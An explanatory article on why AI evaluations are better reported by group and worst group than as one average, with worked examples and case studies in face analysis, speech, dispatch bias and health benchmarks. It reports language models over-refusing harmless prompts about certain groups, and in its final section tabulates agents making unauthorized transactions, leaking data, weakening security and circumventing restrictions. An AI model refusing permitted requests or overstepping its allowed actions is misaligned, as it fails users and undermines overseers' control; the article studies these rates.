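# Reporting AI Evaluation Results by Group and by Worst Group Instead of as a Single Score

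## What are headline, disaggregated and worst-group scores?

People who test an AI system collect thousands of small results, such as a question answered correctly, a face missed or a word misheard. Most publish a single average of these results. They could also publish a separate score for each group of people or kind of task in the test, or the score for the group that the system serves worst. These scores all come from the same raw data, but they can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

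A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule, called the metric, for scoring the responses. The simplest metric is accuracy, the percentage of items a system gets right. Speech recognition engineers more often use the word error rate, roughly the share of words the software gets wrong. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their scores on one or more benchmarks. When a company releases a model, it often also publishes a model card or system card, which describes the intended use, the tests and the known limits in a format that dates from 2019.

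The headline score is the single number used to report a result in announcements and rankings. A subgroup is any part of the test data, or of the affected people, for which someone computes a separate score, and an evaluation that reports such scores is a disaggregated evaluation. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses that term for tests that report performance separately for different groups of people; other researchers also apply it to kinds of task. In the standard approach, described in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), the evaluator sorts the test items by subgroup, then calculates the metric and its margin of error for each subgroup.

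### From group scores to one number

Suppose the test items fall into k groups that do not overlap. Group i holds nᵢ of the N items, and the system scores sᵢ on it. The group's weight, wᵢ, is its share of the test, nᵢ / N. Four summaries follow:

- Micro-average = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ
- Macro-average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k
- Worst-group score = the smallest of s₁, s₂, …, sₖ
- Gap = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, sₖ minus the smallest

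The micro-average is the average over all test items, written as a weighted sum that shows what each group contributes. An ordinary accuracy figure is a micro-average. The weighted sum exactly equals the overall score for accuracy and for any other metric that averages over items.

Take a test with three groups and two invented systems.

| | Share of test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
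| Group 1 | 80% | 95 | 91 |
| Group 2 | 15% | 85 | 88 |
| Group 3 | 5% | 50 | 80 |
| Micro-average | | 91.25 | 90.0 |
| Macro-average | | 76.7 | 86.3 |
| Worst-group score | | 50 | 80 |
| Gap | | 45 | 11 |

System A's micro-average is 0.80 × 95 + 0.15 × 85 + 0.05 × 50 = 91.25, which puts it ahead of B on a leaderboard that ranks by this figure. B does better on every other measure in the lower half of the table. A's four-point lead on the largest group adds 3.2 points to its headline score relative to B's (0.80 × 4), while its thirty-point deficit on the smallest group subtracts only 1.5 (0.05 × 30).

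Which system is better depends on what the reader wants to know. The micro-average estimates how often a system will get an item right if items keep arriving in the same proportions as in the test. The macro-average shows how well it does on a typical group, large or small. The worst-group score shows how low the score falls for any of the groups measured. The gap measures only inequality, so a system that scored 50 for every group would have a gap of zero.

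The macro-average depends on how the evaluator draws the groups, so weighting them equally is still a choice of weights. If the evaluator splits Group 1 into two halves and A scores 95 on each, A's macro-average rises from 76.7 to 81.25, although the system has not changed.

Benchmark designers often make that choice deliberately when they combine many tests into a composite index. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a paper on multilingual training data, averages scores within each category of test and then averages the categories, so that a category with many benchmarks cannot dominate. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of genetic sequences, does the same because 30 of its 100 tasks concern histone modifications and 22 concern promoters, so two of its thirteen categories would make up more than half of a micro-average. The choice made little difference to how *GENEB* ranked 40 models,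 as the micro and macro rankings had a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 would mean identical orders.

So the two averages can agree almost perfectly, but they diverge when a system's scores vary a lot between groups and the groups differ a lot in size. This happens in data on AI coding agents, which are programs that write software changes on their own. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) tabulated 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) from five agents, with the share that maintainers accepted for each type of task. The macro-average over task types puts Claude and Cursor nearly level, at 66% and 67%. The micro-average, which weights each type by its number of requests, works out from the published figures at about 59% for Claude and 65% for Cursor. Claude's two best rates, 88% on build configuration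 and 80% on automated integration, are based on only eight and five requests. In the macro-average, those five requests count for as much as its 250 requests for new features. The micro-average looks like the more trustworthy summary here, which is a reason not to assume that the macro-average is inherently fairer.

The ranking of models can depend on how their scores are summarized. *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) scored four language models on 31 prompts in Saudi dialect and deducted points for errors, so a score could fall below zero. Kimi K3 had the highest plain mean of the prompt scores, with 53.1% to GPT-5.6's 52.6%, but GPT-5.6 led by 54.3% to 52.9% when prompts with more available points counted for more. Gemini 3.7 did best on the worst-prompt score, with −6.2%, compared with −21.2% for Kimi K3 and −44.8% for GPT-5.6. These worst scores are for single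 prompts, not groups of people, and a half-point difference in the mean over 31 prompts is too small a basis for choosing a model. Still, a buyer who fears a disastrous answer more than a mediocre one would compare the worst-prompt scores instead of the averages.

### Where the weights come from

Barocas and colleagues give an extreme example of how a micro-average can hide failure on a small group. A test set has 100 data points, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. The system gets every item from group A right and every item from group B wrong, so its overall accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy on group B is 0%.

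In general, a group with weight w can lower the headline score by at most w × 100 points, however badly the system performs for its members. Real weights are sometimes small. Barocas and colleagues report that women with darker skin made up 7.4% of IJB-A and 4.4% of Adience, two established collections of face images for testing. A system that failed on all of those women in Adience could still have scored 95.6%.

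The 4.4% weight on darker-skinned women is a by-product of how the photographs were gathered, not a judgment about how much the group should count, and the weights in most test sets arise in a similar way. On LMArena, a popular leaderboard renamed Arena in January 2026, visitors set the weights through the prompts they type. They see responses from two language models side by side and vote for the better one, and the platform turns the votes into a ranking. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 of these votes, from April to July 2025, by topic. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development. More than a thousand were only a greeting such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those cases. The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" came up 205 times. Each kind of prompt affects the overall ranking in proportion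 to its volume, so a model that does best on a less common kind gets little credit for it. MiniMax-M1, for example, ranked first in mathematics but 19th overall.

A system's users may not have the same mix of groups as its test set. Suppose that Group 3 makes up 10% of the actual users of systems A and B, and Group 1 only 75%. A's average for those users is then 89.0 and B's is 89.45. A shift of five percentage points from Group 1 to Group 3 is enough to reverse A's lead on the test set.

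Readers who have the three group scores can recompute the average for any mix of users, such as a hospital's patients, a bank's customers or the population of another country. They cannot recover the group scores from the 91.25 alone, because countless combinations produce the same average. This is the most practical argument for publishing group scores, and it does not depend on any view about fairness.

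### Simpson's paradox

The examples so far compared systems on the same test. Comparisons are less reliable when the tests differ. Suppose evaluators test system C on a set of 90% easy items and 10% hard ones, and system D on a set that is half easy and half hard.

| | Easy items | Hard items | Mix in its test (easy/hard) | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 90 | 50 | 90/10 | 86 |
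| System D | 94 | 60 | 50/50 | 77 |

D scores higher than C on both easy and hard items, but its headline score is nine points lower only because its test had a larger share of hard items. C's test was 90% easy items, so its headline score is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86. D's test was half easy and half hard, so its headline score is 0.5 × 94 + 0.5 × 60 = 77. If both systems took the same test, D would score higher, by 90.6 to 86 on C's test and by 77 to 70 on D's.

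Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subpopulations. For example, in early Covid-19 figures, the share of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group. This reversal is possible because each overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, and the weights differed between the two countries.

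A full reversal can occur only if the two systems have different mixes of items and their ranges of group scores overlap. If the mixes are the same, a system that is better in every group is also better overall. The ranges must overlap because an overall score always lies between a system's worst and best group scores. If D's score on hard items had been above C's score on easy ones, no mix could have put C ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which full reversals occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables, but notes that this figure is only as reliable as its assumptions about real data.

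A leaderboard on which every system answers the same items therefore avoids this error. The risk arises when each system is scored on the tasks it was given in real use. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, which covers 7,156 pull requests from a filtered part of the data that Rahman and colleagues used. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes and 66.1% of new features, and the mix of tasks differed between agents. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests, and new features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's. An agent used mostly for documentation would have an inflated overall acceptance rate, whatever its skill.

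Pinna and colleagues find a partial reversal. OpenAI's Codex beats Devin overall, by 77.9% to 61.6%, but trails it on writing tests, by 59.6% to 64.7%. The study is observational, and maintainers may simply approve documentation more readily. Splitting the scores by task removes the distortion from the task mix but does not correct for any other differences between the agents' projects and users.

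Pooling can also hide an effect without reversing it. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The results showed no such spillover when pooled over all contexts, but separating them by context revealed significant deterioration in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

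*Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) uses the term "rank reversal" for cases where two systems' measured order differs from their order on the quantity that matters. The term is useful because applying it requires naming that quantity. Ranking C above D is a rank reversal if the aim is to predict which system will do better on the same stream of work. The scores of 86 and 77 are correct if the aim is only to record how often each system succeeded at the work it happened to receive.

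### People, use cases and stakeholders

Evaluators split results in three ways, and the choice determines whose question the scores can settle.

A split by people sorts the items by the person they concern, such as the speaker in a recording, the person in a photograph or the patient behind a medical record. It lets people check whether a system works as well for people like them as it does for others. Groups may combine attributes. Women with darker skin, for example, are an intersectional subgroup. Acceptable results for women and for darker-skinned people can hide a poor result for this subgroup, just as an overall average can hide a poor result for one group. Overlapping groups also break the simple formula for the micro-average, because a woman with darker skin is counted twice. The evaluator has to calculate it from subgroups that do not overlap.

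A split by use case sorts the items by the work they represent, such as translation, bug fixing or algebra. It helps people choose a tool. Jung and colleagues describe an imaginary team building a tutor for teenagers. The team drops the software categories from the leaderboard data, gives extra weight to explanations suited to the audience, and re-ranks the candidate models on the remaining data.

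A stakeholder is anyone with something to gain or lose from the system's output. Sorting the items by stakeholder often doesn't help, because the same item affects several stakeholders at once. If loan-screening software wrongly approves an application, the bank loses money, and if it wrongly refuses one, the applicant loses a house. Two such systems can have equal accuracy on the same applications even though one makes mostly the first kind of mistake and the other mostly the second. To show the difference, the evaluator has to score the full set of items with a separate metric for each stakeholder. The bank's metric would be the share of bad loans that were approved, and the applicants' would be the share of good applicants who were refused.

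## What has scoring groups of people separately revealed?

Researchers have published separate scores for groups of people in face analysis, speech recognition, object recognition and, most recently, language models. Some of their findings are differences in accuracy, where the system gets the correct answer less often for one group. Others are differences in treatment, where the system responds differently to the same request because it mentions a particular kind of person. A difference in treatment can show up even when nobody knows the right answer.

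### Three gender classifiers

The best-known case concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three such products, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They first examined two existing sets of face photographs, IJB-A and Adience, and counted women with darker skin as 4.4% and 7.4% of the people in them, respectively. Barocas and colleagues and a caption in *Gender Shades* swap these two shares, but only the order given here fits the paper's totals for all darker-skinned people (20.4% of IJB-A and 13.8% of Adience).

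Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because many women sit in those parliaments and the six countries together cover a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist gave each face its final rating on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types. They combined the three lighter types into one group and the three darker types into another. Women with darker skin made up 21.3% of the set.

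| Error rate (%) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Men with lighter skin | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Women with lighter skin | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Men with darker skin | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Women with darker skin | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |

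These differences in accuracy are large. Face++ got one face in ten wrong overall, but more than one in three among women with darker skin. A split by sex alone would have understated the problem, because the 21.3% error rate for women averages 6.0% for those with lighter skin and 34.5% for those with darker skin. A split by skin tone alone would have suggested that Face++ did worse on darker-skinned people in general, when it did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. Across the three products, darker-skinned women accounted for 61% to 72% of all errors.

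The make-up of the test set matters as much as splitting the results by group. If each group's error rate stayed the same but the test set had IJB-A's mix of people, the overall error would drop to about 2.2% for Microsoft, 3.3% for Face++ and 5.1% for IBM. The new set's mix of people therefore more than doubled each product's overall error.

Some of the African portraits were worse photographs, which could have contributed to the errors, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which had good resolution and consistent lighting. The error rates for darker-skinned women were similar to before, at 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, and Microsoft made no mistakes on anybody else. The comparison groups are small (only 91 of these people had lighter skin, about 27 of them women), but a difference this large is hard to attribute to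 photo quality. Buolamwini and Gebru do not claim that skin tone itself causes the errors. The products may have been trained on too few examples of certain face shapes, or of certain ways women dress and wear their hair.

### What the companies did next

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. IBM's gap fell less, from 34.4 to 16.7. Darker-skinned women were still the worst-served group for every product, but their error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 points.

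No group did worse as a result. Error rates for lighter-skinned men, already below 1%, did not rise. In this case, improving results for the worst-served group also lowered the overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, largely because that group had accounted for most of the errors.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the original study had not named. Amazon's product had an overall error rate of 8.7%, and Kairos's had 6.6%. For darker-skinned women the figures were 31.4% and 22.5%. Public naming may well explain why the three named companies did better, but there are no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos to compare with these. The improvement at the three named companies is easier to trust because the researchers had not released the photographs as a test set, so the companies could not simply tune their products to it. One weakness is that the error rates leave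 out any face that the software failed to detect.

### Face recognition

Recognizing someone's face is a different task from guessing their sex. Face recognition software compares two photographs and estimates how likely they are to show the same person. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs the main public tests of this software, reported its own results by group in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). In it, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka complain that people had widely cited the gender classification results as evidence against recognition software, which those studies had never tested.

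In their own test, they ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US police mugshots, applications for visas and immigration benefits, and border crossings. They compared results by sex, by age, and by race or country of birth.

The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the operator sets a threshold above which the pair counts as a match. This can produce two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and a false negative occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it. Almost all operators use one threshold for everybody.

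Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. With a hundredfold difference, a threshold that wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers from the best-served country would wrongly match 1 in 100 pairs from the worst-served one.

Which group had the highest error rate depended on the algorithm, the photographs and the kind of error. With the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. A number of algorithms developed in China, however, had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. With mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. Women had higher false positive rates than men throughout,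 though sex made less difference than race. Rates were also higher for children and old people.

The mugshot results make it hard to name a single worst-served group. African Americans had elevated false positive rates, but they and white people had the lowest false negative rates. A report that gave only one of the two error rates could have described African Americans as among the best served or among the worst. On the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the higher false negative rates, a change that Grother and colleagues attributed to image quality.

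Grother and colleagues make a similar criticism of much of the academic literature. Many studies fix the false positive rate across groups and then compare false negatives. This hides the difference in false positives, which is the larger of the two and the main finding, even though the results are reported by group. It also does not match practice, where the threshold stays constant instead.

False negatives and false positives also hurt different people. A traveler who isn't recognized at a border gate can usually try again, but a false positive in a police search can lead to a false accusation. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) relays NIST's announcement that false positives were more common for African American women in searches against an FBI collection of 1.6 million mugshots.

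Grother and colleagues found some highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups, and according to Price, the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. A buyer in 2019 could therefore have had both a good average and similar scores across groups, but only by comparing products on group scores as well as averages.

The NIST figures describe prototypes that developers submitted by 2019, and the Gender Shades figures describe products that their makers replaced within a year or so. A police force or an airport can't use either set of figures to judge how well a product on sale in 2026 performs. Grother and colleagues advised operators to find out how their own algorithm performs on their own images, and that advice still applies.

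### Speech and household objects

*Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested speech-to-text products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers from five places in the United States. It matched the 19.8 hours of recordings by the speakers' age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, a gap that would be hidden if the two rates were averaged into a single score of 27%.

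The gap was just as large when Koenecke and colleagues compared only phrases that Black and white speakers had both used, which suggests that differences in topic or word choice don't explain it. They therefore attribute it to the part of the software that interprets sounds, which probably had too little training on the pronunciation of African American English. This accuracy gap concerns dialect at least as much as race. As with the face software, these products are old, and their error rates do not apply to the speech software of 2026.

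*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries et al., 2019) applied the same idea to pictures with no people in them. It tested how accurately commercial systems named household items in photographs from Dollar Street, an existing collection that covers homes in about fifty countries. Accuracy was around 10 percentage points lower for the poorest homes, with monthly incomes under $50, than for homes with monthly incomes over $3,500. It was 15 to 20 points lower for items photographed in Somalia or Burkina Faso than for items photographed in the United States.

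This happens because dish soap doesn't look the same everywhere, and not everyone keeps a toothbrush in a bathroom. Group scores can therefore be useful even for systems that never see people's faces or hear their voices, since a system can serve a group badly by failing to recognize their belongings.

### Emergency calls and eleven language models

A language model's information about a person usually comes from words, so researchers can run a cleaner test of how the model treats different groups. They write a request, change only the words that identify the group, and compare the responses. If the responses differ, the changed words are the likely cause.

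In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to rate the urgency of emergency calls. The five-level scale, adapted from one that US dispatchers use, ran from needing no officer to needing specialized personnel immediately. They wrote 15 scenarios, each in two versions. In the five scenarios about religion, one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name and the other had no such detail. In the five about race, one version described the suspect as a Black man. The five about gender swapped a man for a woman. Each model rated each version 30 times in each of two languages, for a total of 19,800 ratings.

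For each model and scenario, Guey and colleagues subtracted the average urgency of one version from that of the other. They then averaged the sizes of these differences, ignoring their direction. A value of 0.2 could mean that the wording changed the urgency of one call in five by one level.

| Average shift in urgency level | Overall | Religion | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.269 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.193 |
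| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.221 | 0.433 | 0.153 | 0.077 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 0.167 | 0.263 | 0.043 | 0.193 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.007 |

These are the three models with the largest overall shifts and the one with the smallest. DeepSeek's overall figure is 8.1 times Llama's, but the difference is only about a quarter of a level. The overall figure also doesn't show which traits each model reacted to. Claude reacted far more strongly to religion than to race. UI-TARS, a small model from ByteDance, reacted to both and hardly at all to gender. An agency choosing a model by its overall figure would not know which callers or suspects it was putting at risk.

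The averages also obscure where the shifts occurred. In the six scenarios where violence was already under way, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation, the models gave almost the same rating regardless of who was involved, and the average shift was 0.015 of a level. In the other nine, which were unclear situations such as loitering or an abandoned bag, the average shift was 0.207. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from these nine. A test limited to clear emergencies would have shown almost no difference between groups.

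Some shifts also ran opposite to the direction one might expect. When a man left a bag in a subway station, mentioning his Muslim appearance raised the urgency rating by an average of 0.385 levels in English. When a man with a backpack loitered near a monument, it lowered the rating by 0.233, mainly because a few models lowered their ratings sharply. Claude's rating fell by 1.67 levels in English and by 2 in Mandarin. If Guey and colleagues had averaged the signed shifts, the increases and decreases would have partly cancelled out, and the models would have looked more even-handed than they were.

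In another scenario, the caller had just been followed home at night. In English, describing the follower as a Black man lowered the urgency by 0.22 of a level. It is unclear who is worse off, because the man is less likely to meet armed police but the caller may wait longer for help.

I would put less weight on the ranking of religion first, gender second and race third. It comes from five scenarios per attribute, and a different five might have changed it. The comparisons also differ, since the gender scenarios swap one label for another while the religion and race scenarios add a label to a neutral text. Guey and colleagues warn against reading the ranking as a general statement about which group the models treat worst.

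### The same calls in Mandarin

In the dispatch study, the overall average shift was nearly identical in the two languages, at 0.133 of a level in English and 0.128 in Mandarin. Someone who saw only these averages would reasonably conclude that language made no difference.

| Average shift in urgency level | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 0.133 | 0.128 |
| Religion | 0.210 | 0.176 |
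| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 |

The effect of gender was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, and the reverse was true for race. The two differences almost cancel in the average. An English-only audit would therefore have missed about half of the gender effect, and a Mandarin-only audit about half of the race effect. A developer can infer little about one language from a clean result in another.

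A model may have been responding to the setting rather than the language itself, because the translator also replaced the streets, cities and institutions with Chinese ones. The words "a Black man" carry different associations in a call from a Chinese city than in a call from an American one. Which of the two is the cause hardly matters to an agency about to use such a system, because the language and the setting occur together in its calls.

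### When any difference counts as bias

Paired requests can mislead researchers, as seems to have happened in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026). Veldanda gave five models a decision that had already been made, such as rejecting a job applicant, and asked for an explanation. The two versions of each request differed only in the personal details that signaled a group, chiefly the name. Across 400 pairs, the explanations differed in length by a mean of 30 words and a median of 13.5, and they also differed in tone, hedging and reading level. The differences were statistically significant on all eight measures, with very small p-values.

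But the test was whether the absolute difference in length was greater than zero, and an absolute difference can never be negative. Two explanations of the same rejection will rarely have exactly the same number of words, so the lengths would probably also differ if one white man's name were replaced with another's. To show that the group matters, one would have to compare the differences between groups with the differences between names from the same group.

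The average shifts in the dispatch study also ignore direction, so they share some of this weakness. It is less serious for them because the clear emergencies provide a rough baseline. The same models and procedure produced shifts close to zero in those cases, which suggests that the much larger shifts elsewhere are more than noise.

### Refusals by target group

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a model can still comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They collected over 7.1 million responses and had two of the 21 models judge them.

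The groups here are the people a request is about. On ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about various groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. The users whose prompts are refused may well belong to the group themselves. When a user wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, the related model Llama-3-8B declined to respond on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

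These are differences in error rates, so they concern accuracy more than treatment. The prompts were not matched across groups, though, and some groups appeared more often in the hateful prompts, which alone would raise their refusal rates. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore recalculated each group's overall refusal rate as if every group had the same mix of hateful and harmless prompts. This changed the rates by up to 1.2 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.2 for Teuken, a European model, which is enough to matter when the differences between groups are only a few points.

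The study's other main claim is that models protect people with disabilities less well than racial and religious groups. The most dramatic figure comes from Airavata, a small Indian model that complied with 9.0% of hateful prompts about people with mental disabilities. But Airavata performed poorly in general. On another benchmark, it refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. The study did not test the large commercial models, and it would be rash to infer much about them from Airavata's results.

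For most of the safer models, the differences in harmful compliance between groups were tiny. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.20% of hateful prompts about women and 0.04% of those about Muslims. The first rate is five times the second, but the difference is only 16 responses in 10,000. The two judges also disagreed substantially about which responses were harmful, although they agreed well about refusals. On this evidence, excessive refusal of harmless prompts about certain groups is better established than unequal compliance with harmful ones.

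### Race combined with gender or income

Gender Shades found its largest errors in a group defined by two attributes together. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) looked for a similar pattern in six language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used multiple-choice questions from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a well-known bias test. Each question describes two people, say a Black man and a white woman, and asks which of them did something, such as trying to buy drugs.

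Half of the questions can't be answered from the text, and the correct choice is that one can't tell. On questions that combined race and gender, five of the six models made this choice at least 99% of the time, which left very little room for differences between groups. The sixth model, Llama 3, made it 24% of the time. Questions that combined race with social and economic status were harder, and the same five models scored between 82% and 91%.

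Some fairness measures reveal little when a model's scores are nearly perfect. Boufaied and colleagues used one that divides one group's rate of favorable answers by another's. If a model almost always says that it can't tell, one group may receive two or three favorable answers and another none, which makes the ratio infinite. Another measure, based on differences between rates, came out near zero for the same models. The plain accuracy figures are more informative here than either measure.

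When the text did contain the answer, Llama 3 made far fewer mistakes than before, but the other five models made more. On the questions about race and economic status, accuracy ranged from 72% to 80% where the correct answer matched a stereotype, and from 58% to 67% where it contradicted one. Accuracy differed because the models sometimes followed the stereotype when the text said otherwise. The overall scores of 67% to 75% would not show this difference.

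On the questions about race and gender, five of the six models did better when the answer contradicted the stereotype. Boufaied and colleagues treat this as a real reversal. I am less sure, because the test seems to have contained few questions with such answers. Llama 3 scored 74% overall and 74% when the answer matched a stereotype, but only 57% when it contradicted one. These scores are consistent only if questions whose answers contradicted a stereotype made up a few percent of the total.

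## What do results split by use case or by stakeholder show?

Splitting scores by use case has revealed some large differences, as has splitting them by group of people. In other evaluations, the average was a fair guide to performance in each use case, but the test included very few of the situations where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Mental health in a medical benchmark

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well language models talk to people about their health. It contains 5,000 conversations. Another language model grades each response against criteria that physicians wrote, and the overall score runs from 0 to 1. Several developers publish this score with their new models. The conversations aren't labeled by medical specialty, so the score doesn't show how a model performs in psychiatry or any other specialty.

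*Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an analysis in the journal BMJ Mental Health, identified 332 conversations about mental health and scored them separately. Across the systems tested, the mental-health score differed only slightly from the overall score, ranging from 0.034 below it to 0.047 above it.

Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, used a broader definition of mental-health conversations that included some about sleep, attention disorders and dementia. Three clinicians reviewed the candidate conversations, and the final set had 610. With the same grading model, GPT-4.1 scored 0.483 on this set and 0.48 on the whole benchmark, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.499 and 0.52. Flathers and colleagues' margins of error were about 0.02 either way, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Both analyses suggest that the overall score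 is a reasonable estimate of how well a model handles a typical mental-health conversation in HealthBench.

Few of the mental-health conversations involve a crisis. In the BMJ Mental Health analysis, postpartum depression made up 26.8% of the 332 conversations (about 89), suicidal crisis 4.5% (about 15), eating disorders 1.5% (about 5) and psychosis 0.9% (about 3). A model that scored zero instead of full marks on all three psychosis conversations would lose 0.009 on the mental-health score and 0.0006 on the overall score. Crises are also rare in the wider selection, where only 19 of the 610 conversations mainly concern suicide or self-harm.

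A separate score for psychosis wouldn't solve the problem either. A model that mishandled one in four conversations about psychosis would still get all three of HealthBench's right 42% of the time. HealthBench can therefore support a claim about mental health in general, but almost none about psychosis, where a chatbot that goes along with a delusion could do serious harm. Only more conversations about psychosis would fix this. The BMJ Mental Health analysis recommends reporting both scores by medical field and the mix of topics in each field. Here the topic mix is more useful, because it shows readers what they can't conclude from the score.

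A score for one field also needs a comparable overall score beside it. Flathers and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower on mental health than its predecessor, GPT-5.5 (0.610 versus 0.624). Kimi K3 trailed Kimi K2.6 by more (0.568 versus 0.627). They concluded that mental-health conversations don't automatically get better as models advance.

That conclusion looks doubtful for the OpenAI pair. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both models' results on all of HealthBench, where the uncorrected score also fell, from 58.4 to 55.6 out of 100, so the drop was not limited to mental health. It may also have had more to do with length than with quality. Sol's answers were about a quarter shorter, and longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria. After OpenAI corrected for length, Sol was slightly ahead, by 57.0 to 56.5.

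### Seven kinds of mistake at work

Another split in the same system card shows much larger differences. OpenAI gave its models tasks in simulated workplace software, such as email, messaging and sales tools, and counted how often they did something the user didn't want. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks tricky, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely.

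OpenAI ran every task with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tell the model when to stop and ask the user, for example before making a purchase or sending certain messages. Users get the policy by default. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol is an earlier model.

| Unwanted outcomes (%) | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
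|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data exfiltration (leaking data) | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorized external messages | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Weakening security | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Destructive actions | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Service disruption | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

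Without the policy, Sol's overall rate was 18.8%, but almost no one would have faced that level of risk. The rate would have been twice as high for a company that let Sol buy things, and close to zero for one that worried only about outages. The policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by four-fifths, which makes sense for an instruction to ask before buying, but it cut unauthorized messages by only about a third.

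For Astra, the policy lowered the overall rate from 3.4% to 3.0%, but data exfiltration rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. The table has no margins of error or task counts, so this small rise may be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that the policy makes Astra safer with confidential data, though a buyer who saw only the overall rates would probably assume it did. With the policy, the most common failure for both models also changes from unauthorized transactions to data exfiltration.

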